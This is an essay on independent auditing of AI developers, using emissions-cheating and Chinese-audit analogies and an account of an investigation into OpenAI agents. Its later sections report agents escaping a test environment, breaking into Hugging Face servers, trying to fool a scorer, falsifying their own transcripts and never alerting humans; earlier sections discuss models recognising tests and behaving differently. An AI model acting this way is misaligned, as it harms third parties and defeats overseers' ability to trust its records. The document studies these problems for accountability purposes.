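# Verifying AI systems without the developer's permission: the access, tools and legal standing that independent auditors need

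## What it means to verify a developer's claims instead of trusting them

In AI auditing, people outside an AI company check its systems and the company itself. An auditor may test a model, read the developer's internal documents or interview its staff, and then reports whether the evidence supports a claim about the system. Financial auditors and product-testing laboratories do comparable work in older industries, but AI auditing is young and voluntary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) surveyed the practice as of December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and that evaluators depended on developers' goodwill for any access.

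Developers regularly make claims such as "this model will not help with a cyberattack". In November 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model as Claude Mythos, for organisations that apply for it, and Claude Fable, for everyone. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) attributes Fable's wider release to its "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards". These are classifiers, programs that screen out high-risk requests. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), they block penetration testing (trial break-ins) and exploit generation (writing code that takes advantage of a security flaw), and another model, Opus 4.8, answers the blocked cybersecurity requests.

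In early testing, the new Fable blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than the previous version, and Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as ever. Both can be true if the old classifiers blocked a lot of harmless requests. But weaker safeguards would also block fewer requests, and a customer can't tell from the 60% figure which explanation is right.

### What the reader has to believe

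A reader with only the developer's word has to trust that the company ran the tests, that the tests would have caught a determined attacker, that the company published the bad results along with the good ones, and that the version on sale is the version it tested, with the same filters switched on. All of this may be true, but the reader can't tell, because a false account would read the same.

An audit at the developer's invitation helps because someone outside the company has watched the model at work. Help Net Security reports that the UK AI Security Institute, the evaluation group METR and a firm called Frontier Design all tested the model underlying Fable 5.2 before its release. But the public then has to trust that the developer provided the right version and allowed enough time, and that the auditor would have published a damning result even at the risk of not being invited back. Brundage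 and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of such assessments, usually under contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

An auditor with the right to choose which version to examine, demand the logs and publish without the developer's permission removes most of those doubts. The reader must still trust the auditor, its tools and the completeness of the records. Completeness is especially hard to check, because an auditor can examine every log it receives without learning that others are missing.

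Verifying a claim means reaching a conclusion about it from evidence that the party making it could not easily have falsified or withheld, while trusting it means accepting it on that party's word, reputation or incentives. Every real audit falls somewhere between the two. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, which both had auditors, as a warning about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

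An honest auditor's findings can also be accurate for the system it examined but not for the one the reader cares about, which the same paper calls an abstraction error. With Fable and Mythos, for example, the claim "This model will not help with a cyberattack" has to be about the model plus its classifiers, in one product, with the settings in use at the time, because Anthropic offers the underlying model to vetted customers for cybersecurity work. A clean audit of Fable would be little evidence about Mythos, or about Fable itself after someone at Anthropic had changed a threshold.

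### Three kinds of access

The usual vocabulary for what an auditor can see comes from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which took some terms from software and security testing and added others.

With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs. To test the cyberattack claim, the auditor asks for malicious code in many ways, including the disguised requests known as jailbreaks, and counts how many succeed. A single success refutes the claim, but refusals cannot prove it because there are too many possible inputs to try. The auditor also cannot study the filter separately from the model behind it, so a refusal does not show how the model would behave if the filter failed.

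White-box access lets an auditor examine a model's weights (the numbers set by training), activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer) and gradients (which measure how small changes would alter the output). The auditor can use the gradients to calculate an attack instead of guessing at one. It can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to find out whether its refusals hide an ability it still has. Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access. For example, it may let the auditor see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. The form closest to white-box access, which Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box, lets the auditor run any analysis on the weights but not copy them.

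Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model: training data, code, documents, internal test results and staff. With it, an auditor might learn that the company's own testers got past the classifier last month, and what the company did about it. Documents alone may not be enough to find this out. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. He said auditors mainly need access to people.

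*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum. It argues that such access works whatever the system's inner design, carries fewer risks than deeper access, and is sure to produce results that match how the system behaves in practice. Casper and colleagues also find black-box tests useful and object only to stopping there. However, the claim that the results are sure to match the system's behavior in practice has become less credible since the paper was published.

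### Models that recognise a test

Testing fails as a way to verify a developer's claims if a model behaves one way in a test and another way in use. Recent models have a lot of evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a figure from Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, the document of test results published with the model. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviewed transcripts of automated tests, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. In 43% of them the score was 6 or more, which means that the readouts tied an awareness of being tested to something the model chose to do. The figures for three earlier Claude models were 36%, 35% and 32%. cheema objects that the card offers little or no estimate of how far the awareness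 changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

Other evidence suggests that a model's belief that it is being tested can shift its behaviour in either direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task with a planted opportunity to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

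*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, by Hsu and Arnesen at OpenAI (2026), found the reverse. All six models studied did worse on a safety test than in comparable real use. The following figures are from Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). On the test, which checked whether models respect warnings, the gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, against 4.6% to 23.5% in real use. Performance depended on what the models guessed the test was for. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed correctly, but in only 22.8% when they took it for a test of resistance to planted malicious instructions. When Hsu and Arnesen told the models only that this was an evaluation, performance did not change significantly.

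So an auditor can't correct a good test result by subtracting a fixed percentage. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so test scores still help to rank models. But they are a poor guide to how often a given model will misbehave after release. Finding the gap between test results and real use also required records of real use, which a developer has and a black-box auditor does not.

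Auditors who work openly may also get different answers because of who they appear to be. Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, varied the user's apparent identity while keeping the tasks the same. Models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI lab, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but Transluce's head, Jacob Steinhardt, says this is no longer visible in newer models.

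### Four levels of assurance

If every audit leaves something to be taken on trust, its readers need to know how much. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for audits of the most advanced developers. They give their cost estimates "with very high uncertainty", and their dates for the upper levels assume heavy investment.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What it can catch | What it can miss | Readiness and cost |
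|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions, safety classifiers on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment | Feasible now; $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, samples of logs, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026; $1 million or more |
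| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access to all models, authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including major hidden training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties | Possibly early 2027; several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Wholly new evasion methods; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027; several million dollars a year |

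The paper's sample conclusion for AAL-1 concerns the cyberattack claim. After three weeks of queries, the auditor writes that "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks", which is a much weaker claim than "this model will not help". At AAL-2, the auditor could remove every safeguard, repeat a sample of the company's own tests and check that the audited model matches the one on sale. Audits seriously address the possibility that the company is lying only at AAL-3 and above.

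Brundage and colleagues rate the best practice of late 2025 as AAL-1, and count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits to reach that level. Most assessments fell short of it. The researchers recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Some of them work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, so they have a stake in the demand for audits. Their definitions are still useful, mainly because they list what an audit at each level would miss.

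The scale does not give auditors a way to obtain access. The upper levels require the most access, and an auditor without legal powers can get it only with the developer's consent. A developer with something to hide is the least likely to agree to an AAL-3 audit, even though it is the developer most worth auditing at that level.

### The auditor's legal standing

Legal standing here means more than the right to sue, and it has three parts. The first is a right to demand access, which lets an auditor examine weights and logs or question staff without the developer's consent. The second is protection for testing, which matters even to someone who tests a model through an ordinary account. Trying to get a model to write malicious code can look like misuse, and the tester may lose the account or be sued. Brundage and colleagues want safe harbours, which are promises or laws that shield good-faith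 testers who follow established good practice. The third is the legal effect of a finding. A regulator might have to act on it, a buyer might be free to cancel a contract, or it might have no consequences.

Auditors need protection, a right of access and findings that have consequences, but they can have one without the others. A tester who has protection but no right of access can only test the system from outside, and an auditor who has access can still be ignored if the findings have no effect. Refusing access should also have a consequence. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company withholds access without adequate justification, as standards for financial auditors already provide.

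### Why developers limit access

Developers have serious reasons to limit auditors' access, and the most serious is the risk of theft. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without classifiers, so the cyberattack claim would no longer hold, and each additional person with access makes a leak more likely. Brundage and colleagues, who want deep access, acknowledge this danger. At least two frontier companies have already had research secrets stolen. They also grant that an auditor who works for several developers may carry trade secrets from one to another. Checking whether a model behaves differently under test requires records of real use, but these are other people's conversations, and privacy law limits who may read some of that data. A published report that explains how a safeguard failed can also show readers how to get past it.

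The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, supports outside assessment "where appropriate" in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), but warns that few organisations can do it rigorously and securely. It also warns that assessors may be unable to repeat a developer's tests exactly if those tests depend on trade secrets or on infrastructure the developer cannot safely share. The paper describes developers as engaging assessors at the times and depths most likely to give a useful signal, which leaves the developer to judge what is useful.

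Most of these reasons concern how an auditor should inspect a system, and only some concern whether it should inspect the system at all. Companies negotiating a merger already show each other secrets in "clean rooms", isolated environments with a restricted team, and de facto white-box access applies much the same idea to model weights. The tools are immature, however. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute tried out one system for tests that protect both sides' secrets, but by the end of 2025 it had run only on small models that were not in commercial use. The worry about publication is harder to solve with technical tools, because somebody has to decide whether a passage is dangerous or merely embarrassing. The developer usually knows most about it, and readers of a redacted report can't check the decision.

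Five questions bring out the differences between one arrangement for checking a developer and another.

1. Who grants access? It may be the developer, a regulator or a court, or nobody, if the auditor just buys an account.
2. What can the auditor see? A product, a model's internals and a company's files support very different conclusions.
3. Why does the evidence deserve belief? The answer depends on how easily the developer could have faked it, trimmed it or prepared for it.
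4. Who controls publication? A developer may be able to delay a report, cut it or stop it altogether.
5. What does refusal cost? If a developer loses nothing by saying no, access lasts for as long as the developer finds it convenient.

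## How access was forced in two other industries: Volkswagen's emissions and the audits of Chinese companies

In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had used software to cheat American emissions tests on its diesel cars. Researchers had caught the company by using a test that the software did not recognise as a test. In 2022 China let American inspectors examine the audits of Chinese companies for the first time, after refusing for more than a decade. It agreed because the United States had threatened to bar Chinese companies from American stock markets. AI auditors could try both methods, but AI models differ from cars and shares in ways that make each harder to use.

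### How the software recognised the official test

A carmaker needs a certificate from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can sell a model, and a similar approval from the California Air Resources Board (CARB) to sell it in California. Both agencies rely on a laboratory test in which a driver runs the car on rollers, following a fixed schedule of speeds, while instruments measure its exhaust. The main American schedule lasts about 31 minutes and covers just under 18 kilometres. It is the same for every car, which makes results comparable but also means carmakers know exactly what the test will look like.

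Volkswagen's software compared that pattern with the position of the car's steering wheel, its speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. On rollers, for example, the wheels turn while the steering wheel barely moves. The pollution controls worked fully only when the readings matched the test. Otherwise the car gave off far more nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and harm the lungs. American law calls such software a defeat device and bans it. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars emitted up to 40 times more pollution than the standards allow.

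Regulators also tested cars that had been in use for years, but again on rollers. Thompson, Carder and colleagues noted in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014) that no American rule required road tests of passenger cars' emissions, although heavy-duty vehicles had such a requirement. So regulators could repeat the official test for years without seeing the problem. Volkswagen had been installing the device since the 2009 model year.

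### What outsiders measured on the road

European researchers had found that diesel cars exceeded their nitrogen oxide limits by an average of four to seven times on certain roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired a team at West Virginia University to find out whether the same was true in the United States. Slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) show that the team proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000. Even the most basic audit on the AI Assurance Levels scale would cost at least four times as much.

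The team rented two cars and got a third from a private owner. It fitted each with a portable emissions measurement system, which samples and analyses exhaust gas while the car is moving. The equipment and two people added more than 300 kilograms to each car's weight. The team drove on highways, on city streets in Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and up a mountain road that climbs about 1,000 metres. It also drove one car from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. Two of the cars then went through the official test at CARB's laboratory. The legal limit was 0.043 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre.

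| Car | Official laboratory test | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| A: Volkswagen, 2.0-litre engine, rented | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B: Volkswagen, 2.0-litre engine, from a private owner | 0.016 g/km, less than 40% of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit; about 6 times on the Seattle trip |
| C: another make, 3.0-litre engine, rented | Not tested | Close to the limit on most routes; about 10 times on the mountain road |

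Thompson and colleagues had ruled out several innocent explanations. They had scanned all three cars for fault codes and found none. They had also run car B through the official test with both portable and laboratory instruments attached. The portable equipment measured 0.015 grams per kilometre and the laboratory's measured 0.018, so the portable equipment was, if anything, reading slightly low. Car C, which controlled pollution by injecting urea into the exhaust as car B did, mostly stayed close to the limit, so it was hard to argue that no diesel could meet the standard on a real road.

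But the measurements could not show why the two cars polluted so much. The study suggested that car B's catalyst might be too small, or that the car might be set to use less urea so that drivers could refill it less often. It did not name the manufacturers, and it limited its conclusions to the three cars. After the EPA made its accusations public, the university's news service, WVU Today, confirmed in *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) that the two high emitters were Volkswagens.

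### What needed a regulator

The researchers did not need Volkswagen's permission to run the road tests or publish the results. They also tested the two Volkswagens in CARB's laboratory, where both passed. This made the cars' bad failures on the road much more suspicious, because the road results alone might have suggested that the cars were ordinary ones that did not meet the standard.

CARB and the EPA got an explanation from Volkswagen by using powers that a university does not have. Volkswagen at first blamed the high emissions on technical problems. The regulators kept investigating and refused to approve the company's 2016 diesels until it could explain the results. The EPA's refusal halted sales of those cars in the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service. According to CARB's *Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan*, Volkswagen admitted to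 officials in early September 2015 that the device existed, almost 16 months after the university's report.

The regulators had this leverage because each approval covered only one model year, so Volkswagen needed their permission again to sell its next cars. If approval had lasted indefinitely, the regulators would have had to build a case for revoking it while Volkswagen kept selling cars.

On 18 September the EPA issued a formal notice of violation, and CARB gave the company 45 business days to propose a recall. A week later the EPA said it would start screening for defeat devices, and CARB told all manufacturers that it would do the same. On 2 November CARB (2015) told Volkswagen that the screening had found evidence of a defeat device in its 3.0-litre diesels too, none of which were among the three cars the university had tested.

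In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three crimes, including obstruction of justice for destroying documents about the scheme, according to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty*. The cars were also evidence, but Volkswagen could not destroy them in the same way because customers owned them. About 590,000 had been sold with defeat devices, according to the EPA. An auditor who relies on a company's internal records has no such backup if the records disappear.

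### Why American inspectors could not check Chinese audits

Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must have an outside firm audit their accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects these audit firms. Its inspectors select some of a firm's audits, read the working papers (the record of what the auditors checked and concluded), and question the people who did the work. They check whether the auditor did the job properly, which investors cannot tell from the published accounts, but do not audit the company again. No similar body inspects AI auditors, though registering them with a state would be a step towards one.

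The Board has authority over any firm that audits a company listed in the United States, wherever the firm is based. Chinese authorities would not allow it to inspect firms in mainland China or Hong Kong. They argued that foreign inspections infringed the country's sovereignty and that working papers could contain state secrets. Chinese law also forbids firms from giving the papers to a foreign regulator without official approval, so a firm that cooperated with the Board could be breaking the law at home.

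The worry about secrets had some basis, since the Chinese state owned some of the companies. But the ban covered every working paper, sensitive or not, so it would have hidden careless audits as well as military secrets. American investors were buying shares based on audits that their own regulator could not examine.

### How the 2020 Act made refusal expensive

The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act became law in December 2020. The Board must determine whether a foreign authority's position prevents it from fully inspecting or investigating audit firms. If so, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, identifies the listed companies that use those firms. The Act originally required the Commission to ban trading in their shares, on exchanges and over the counter, after three consecutive years without inspection. Congress cut the period to two years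 in December 2022.

On 16 December 2021 the Board determined that it could not do its job in mainland China or Hong Kong. The law firm Orrick (2022) reports that China softened its position the following April. On 26 August 2022 the two sides signed an agreement on inspections.

The Board tested the agreement before accepting that it gave inspectors access. Under the conditions in the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022), inspectors had to be able to choose firms and audits without consulting the Chinese authorities, see working papers with nothing removed, and question anyone involved in an audit. Staff then spent September to November in Hong Kong testing this on two firms. The National Law Review quotes the Board's conclusion that Chinese authorities "did not obstruct" its ability to inspect and investigate completely. On 15 December 2022 the Board withdrew its earlier determination, which restarted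 the three-year count before any company had reached the limit.

The Board's chair, Erica Williams, said the access was "only possible because of the leverage Congress created" (PCAOB, 2022). She had an interest in praising the law, but the timing supports her claim. Talks had failed for more than a decade, and the two sides reached an agreement about 20 months after the Act became law. The Chinese government was blocking the inspections, but the penalty would have fallen on the companies. The threat worked because the government cared whether those companies could raise money in New York.

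As of December 2025, the PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* listed no determinations in effect. The Board must reconsider at least once a year whether to issue one, so a new two-year countdown could start if China blocked inspections again.

### Why a road test is harder with an AI model

Someone who rents a car can drive it anywhere without the manufacturer knowing. A hosted AI model runs on the developer's servers, so every question an auditor asks goes through the company being checked. The developer can see which account sent the question and may be able to work out that it is part of a test. An auditor can use ordinary accounts and spread the questions out, but the company still has a record of every question.

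The developer can also change the model or its filters overnight, whereas regulators could repeat their measurements on another Volkswagen of the same model year. An auditor who reports a dangerous answer may find a week later that nobody can reproduce it, perhaps because the company has rightly fixed the problem. Outsiders then can't tell how long the fault existed or how many people it affected. Models with public weights are much more like cars, because anyone can download a copy and test it in private. But the copy does not show how a company's hosted version behaves with the company's own filters added.

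A model may detect a test even when its developer doesn't know about it. Volkswagen's software checked only a few fixed signals, so it treated a road test as ordinary driving even though the car had a tube on its exhaust and carried gas bottles. A model with evaluation awareness can recognize a test from almost anything in the text, such as an unlikely scenario or a temptation that seems too convenient. It may also behave differently during a test without anyone at the company having planned it, so a gap between test results and real use would not be evidence of fraud.

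The main strength of the West Virginia team's method was that it required nothing from Volkswagen. For an AI model, the closest equivalent to the team's road tests would be to examine what the model does for its real users, but the developer holds those records.

The team could also compare its results with a legal limit. Emitting thirty-five times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides was clearly a violation, and the regulators knew what to ask about. No similar limit exists for how often a model may help with a cyberattack. If an auditor showed that a model behaves worse than its developer claimed, regulators might still disagree about whether that broke any rule.

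### Whether market access would work on AI developers

A threat to keep a product off the market does not depend on secrecy, so it would still work despite most of these problems. A law could bar developers from selling a model unless auditors can choose which version to examine, see complete records and speak to staff. Developers could still require auditors to work on their premises, to reduce the risk of theft. In the United States, however, a developer does not need a certificate to release a model, so regulators have no equivalent of Volkswagen's 2016 approvals to withhold.

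The timing would also have to change. Two or three years is a reasonable wait for annual audits, but a developer can replace a model several times in that period. If the wait were much shorter, a ban could punish a company that was still arranging secure access in good faith. A ban would also hurt customers who had built their work around the model, just as a delisting hurts shareholders, and a developer might bet that the government would back down. A small country would have even less leverage, because a developer might stop selling there.

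Neither method is much use for unreleased models. Nobody outside the company can buy one to test it, and a ban on sales puts little pressure on a developer that is keeping the model for its own research. By the time the developer wants to sell the model, its staff might have been using it for months. To check it earlier, an auditor would need either an invitation or a legal right to inspect models that are not for sale.

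## The investigation of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could break into software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now publicly available, and the other was an internal research model. The test ran tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that use a computer to carry out many steps without a person directing each one. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents escaped their closed test environment by exploiting a flaw in a server that supplied their software packages. They found login details exposed online, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production dataset server workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on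 19 July, connected it with Hugging Face the next day and admitted responsibility on 21 July.

The research model was not for sale, so outsiders needed OpenAI's cooperation to find out what the model had done. OpenAI was under pressure to explain itself. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that the company's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions, and that OpenAI had promised to publish a technical report. Five days later, OpenAI agreed to give three outside researchers access.

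### The terms of the invitation

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an unusually full account of the terms of the investigation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra are METR staff. Ryan Greenblatt, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, worked under contract to METR. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

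They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free credits that OpenAI gave them to run its models. This is nearly six times what the West Virginia team received for its road tests. An investigator without free credits might not have been able to afford the work.

The investigators could not run the research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't run it either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. The investigators also had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, so they had to ask for each set of data and rely on OpenAI's staff to extract it.

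The two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they meant for release?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did their reasoning develop?
5. Did they try to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the seventh question. The request was reasonable, since the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into in the way the test requires, and it was usually agents with impossible tasks that started looking for ways to cheat. But the question directs attention to the test's creators, and the agreement left out those about OpenAI's own role, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the company's safeguards worked and whether its planned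 remedies were adequate.

OpenAI also set the period under investigation, from 26 June, when it said agents first gained administrator access to the software server, to 13 July, when it said they last made a meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The investigators could compare the end date with Hugging Face's own account, but checking the start date was out of scope. The scope also excluded the improvised message boards that agents had been using in training since May, and the agents' further break-ins to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

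Even within those dates, the questions did not cover some of the most important decisions. OpenAI reported that on 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual scanning of the internal network. Staff traced it to the same cybersecurity test and to agents using the software server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. An outside investigator would want to know who gave that advice, what they had seen and whether anyone disagreed, but Wijk and colleagues were there to study the agents' behaviour and had no mandate to examine the company's conduct.

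### How the investigators checked for missing records

The investigators could partly check whether anything was missing by comparing two kinds of record. They had recovered more than 70,000 messages and files from a copy of the main message board, and they had transcripts that each recorded a single agent's actions and written reasoning. If the transcripts were complete, each message on the board should correspond to an action in one of them.

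On the second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. They drew 100 messages from the board at random and found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, but they could trace only three of those to an agent in the transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then tried to trace about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, and concluded that the transcripts covered only roughly 30% of the activity.

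OpenAI then collected a much larger set with a simple search for any agent that had used the main board between 7 and 13 July, which brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators drew another 100 messages and had an AI agent look for the origin of each one. It found the exact action behind 93. For six more, it identified the agent but not the action, mostly because the transcript ended early or was missing a section. It could not trace the last one.

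Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts recorded a bit over 90% of it. The second figure is somewhat uncertain because it comes from a sample of only 100. Based on the 93 exact matches alone, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 97%.

This test is more convincing because the investigators already had the full copy of the board when OpenAI put together the larger set of transcripts two weeks later. If OpenAI had held back the transcripts of a few very active agents, those agents' messages would still have been on the board without matching transcripts.

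However, the test would miss an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the main board, because the search would not have found its transcript and the board would contain no messages from it. The test also depends on the copy of the board being accurate. OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, and by 19 July agents had gained administrator permissions that might have let them edit or delete entries. The investigators found agents that tried to delete messages but none that succeeded, and they thought it unlikely that anything important had changed. Agents also communicated through other channels, but OpenAI estimated that the copy held at least 95% of their unauthorised communication on the software server. The investigators' understanding was consistent with that estimate, though they had not looked into it carefully.

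The investigators used a similar spot check on timing. The transcripts did not record when each action took place, and OpenAI said it did not have enough time or computing power to reconstruct this. The investigators therefore estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see the clock, then asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions. Their estimates for that sample were correct to within a few minutes. The check required little work from OpenAI and let the investigators test their method before using it for the whole incident.

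### What the records showed

About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues found from the transcripts that, within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the answer to any task. But the agents had read the research paper describing the test, and they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for getting the answer in the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI was not using any such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, written before the investigators' report, had described the agents' goal as stealing the answers to the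 test.

In its report, published the same day, OpenAI says the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host material relevant to their tasks, including solutions. Wijk and colleagues had not seen that report before publication, so they were not simply restating the company's account of the motive.

They also published findings that were unflattering to OpenAI. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task and then carried on. One refused to take part after it recognised another agent's activity as malicious. A search of all the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it did so.

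### Transcripts that the agents had falsified

The agents believed that a scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had reached an answer, so many of them also looked for ways to change the record. This damaged the evidence. The investigators found at least 96 transcripts, over 7% of the total, with entries that did not match what the agent had done. They learned of this only on the third visit, after an earlier search for deception had missed it.

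All the falsified entries the investigators found were small experiments and easy to recognise. In one, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed one word, but the transcript showed another. The investigators looked for cases where an agent had falsified many entries or used falsified entries to hide something important, but found none. They acknowledged that a really successful falsification might leave nothing to find. But they thought this would have been a big leap from the small experiments, and that they would have found some cases of intermediate seriousness if agents had got that far.

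The argument is sensible, but it depends on how good the search was. The AI model that did the search missed some cases the investigators already knew about, including one by the agent that had started the board, so the true share of falsified transcripts is probably somewhat higher than 7%.

OpenAI stated that it had not removed anything from the transcripts, and the investigators saw no sign that it had. But the systems under investigation had tampered with the records, apparently without OpenAI's knowledge, whereas auditors usually worry about tampering by the company. An honest developer could unknowingly hand over false evidence in this way. Tamper-evident logs, which reveal later changes, would help only if they recorded the true action in the first place.

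### Analysis by a model that took part in the attack

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, tokens being the word fragments in which models process text. Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. Wijk and colleagues list three ways this could have misled them.

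The analysis agents made ordinary errors. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check. The investigators ran twelve searches across the full set of transcripts but did not have time to read and use much of the output from three of them.

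The analysis may also have been too lenient toward the agents. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository, with a label that made it look like routine diagnostics. The analysis agent that described this did not make clear that the submission was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it said the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the submission. The investigators suspected that some of this leniency had carried over into their own impressions of the incident.

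Finally, GPT-5.6 Sol might have lied in its analysis. It had worked with other agents on activity that it knew to be unwanted, and it was now reading long accounts of agents doing the same. The investigators noticed no lies, but they were not confident that they would have caught them.

Using a different model would have reduced the last two risks, but sending the transcripts to another company's hosted model would have disclosed OpenAI's unpublished research to a competitor. The investigators could instead have run a model with public weights inside OpenAI's offices, though a less capable one might have made more mistakes. Repeating even a small part of the analysis with an unrelated model would have shown whether the conclusions depended on the choice of model.

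Wijk and colleagues say that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI help, and that relying on this help left them less sure of their conclusions than they would be about a simpler incident that people could investigate by hand.

### How OpenAI could change the report

OpenAI had agreed that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work in general, but it could redact any other information that was not already public. Because the investigators were there to examine records that nobody outside the company had seen, OpenAI could redact most of what they learned.

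OpenAI also limited the investigators to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning in the published report, to protect its intellectual property. The private version had over 100, and the published one paraphrases some of what it could not quote. The concern is legitimate, because a rival might learn from raw reasoning how OpenAI trains its models. But the limit makes it harder for readers to judge the agents' motives, including whether an agent understood that it was doing wrong, because for many agents they have only the investigators' interpretation of the reasoning.

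OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model, the size of some agents' budgets, and part of the method behind a second estimate of how much data was missing. That estimate agreed with the result of the message-tracing test, but readers can't check it.

The 2026 terms let OpenAI cut information from the report, but they also let the investigators tell readers that it had done so. The report marks many of its redactions where they occur and states on its first page that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. The previous year's terms were stricter. When METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI had tested an open-weight model for dangerous abilities, its nondisclosure agreement required it to submit its post for OpenAI's "review and approval".

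OpenAI influenced the report through comments as well as redactions. It commented on drafts four times between 2 and 24 August, and in response the investigators corrected errors and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. In a footnote, they acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they worried a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. They write that these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process", but they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

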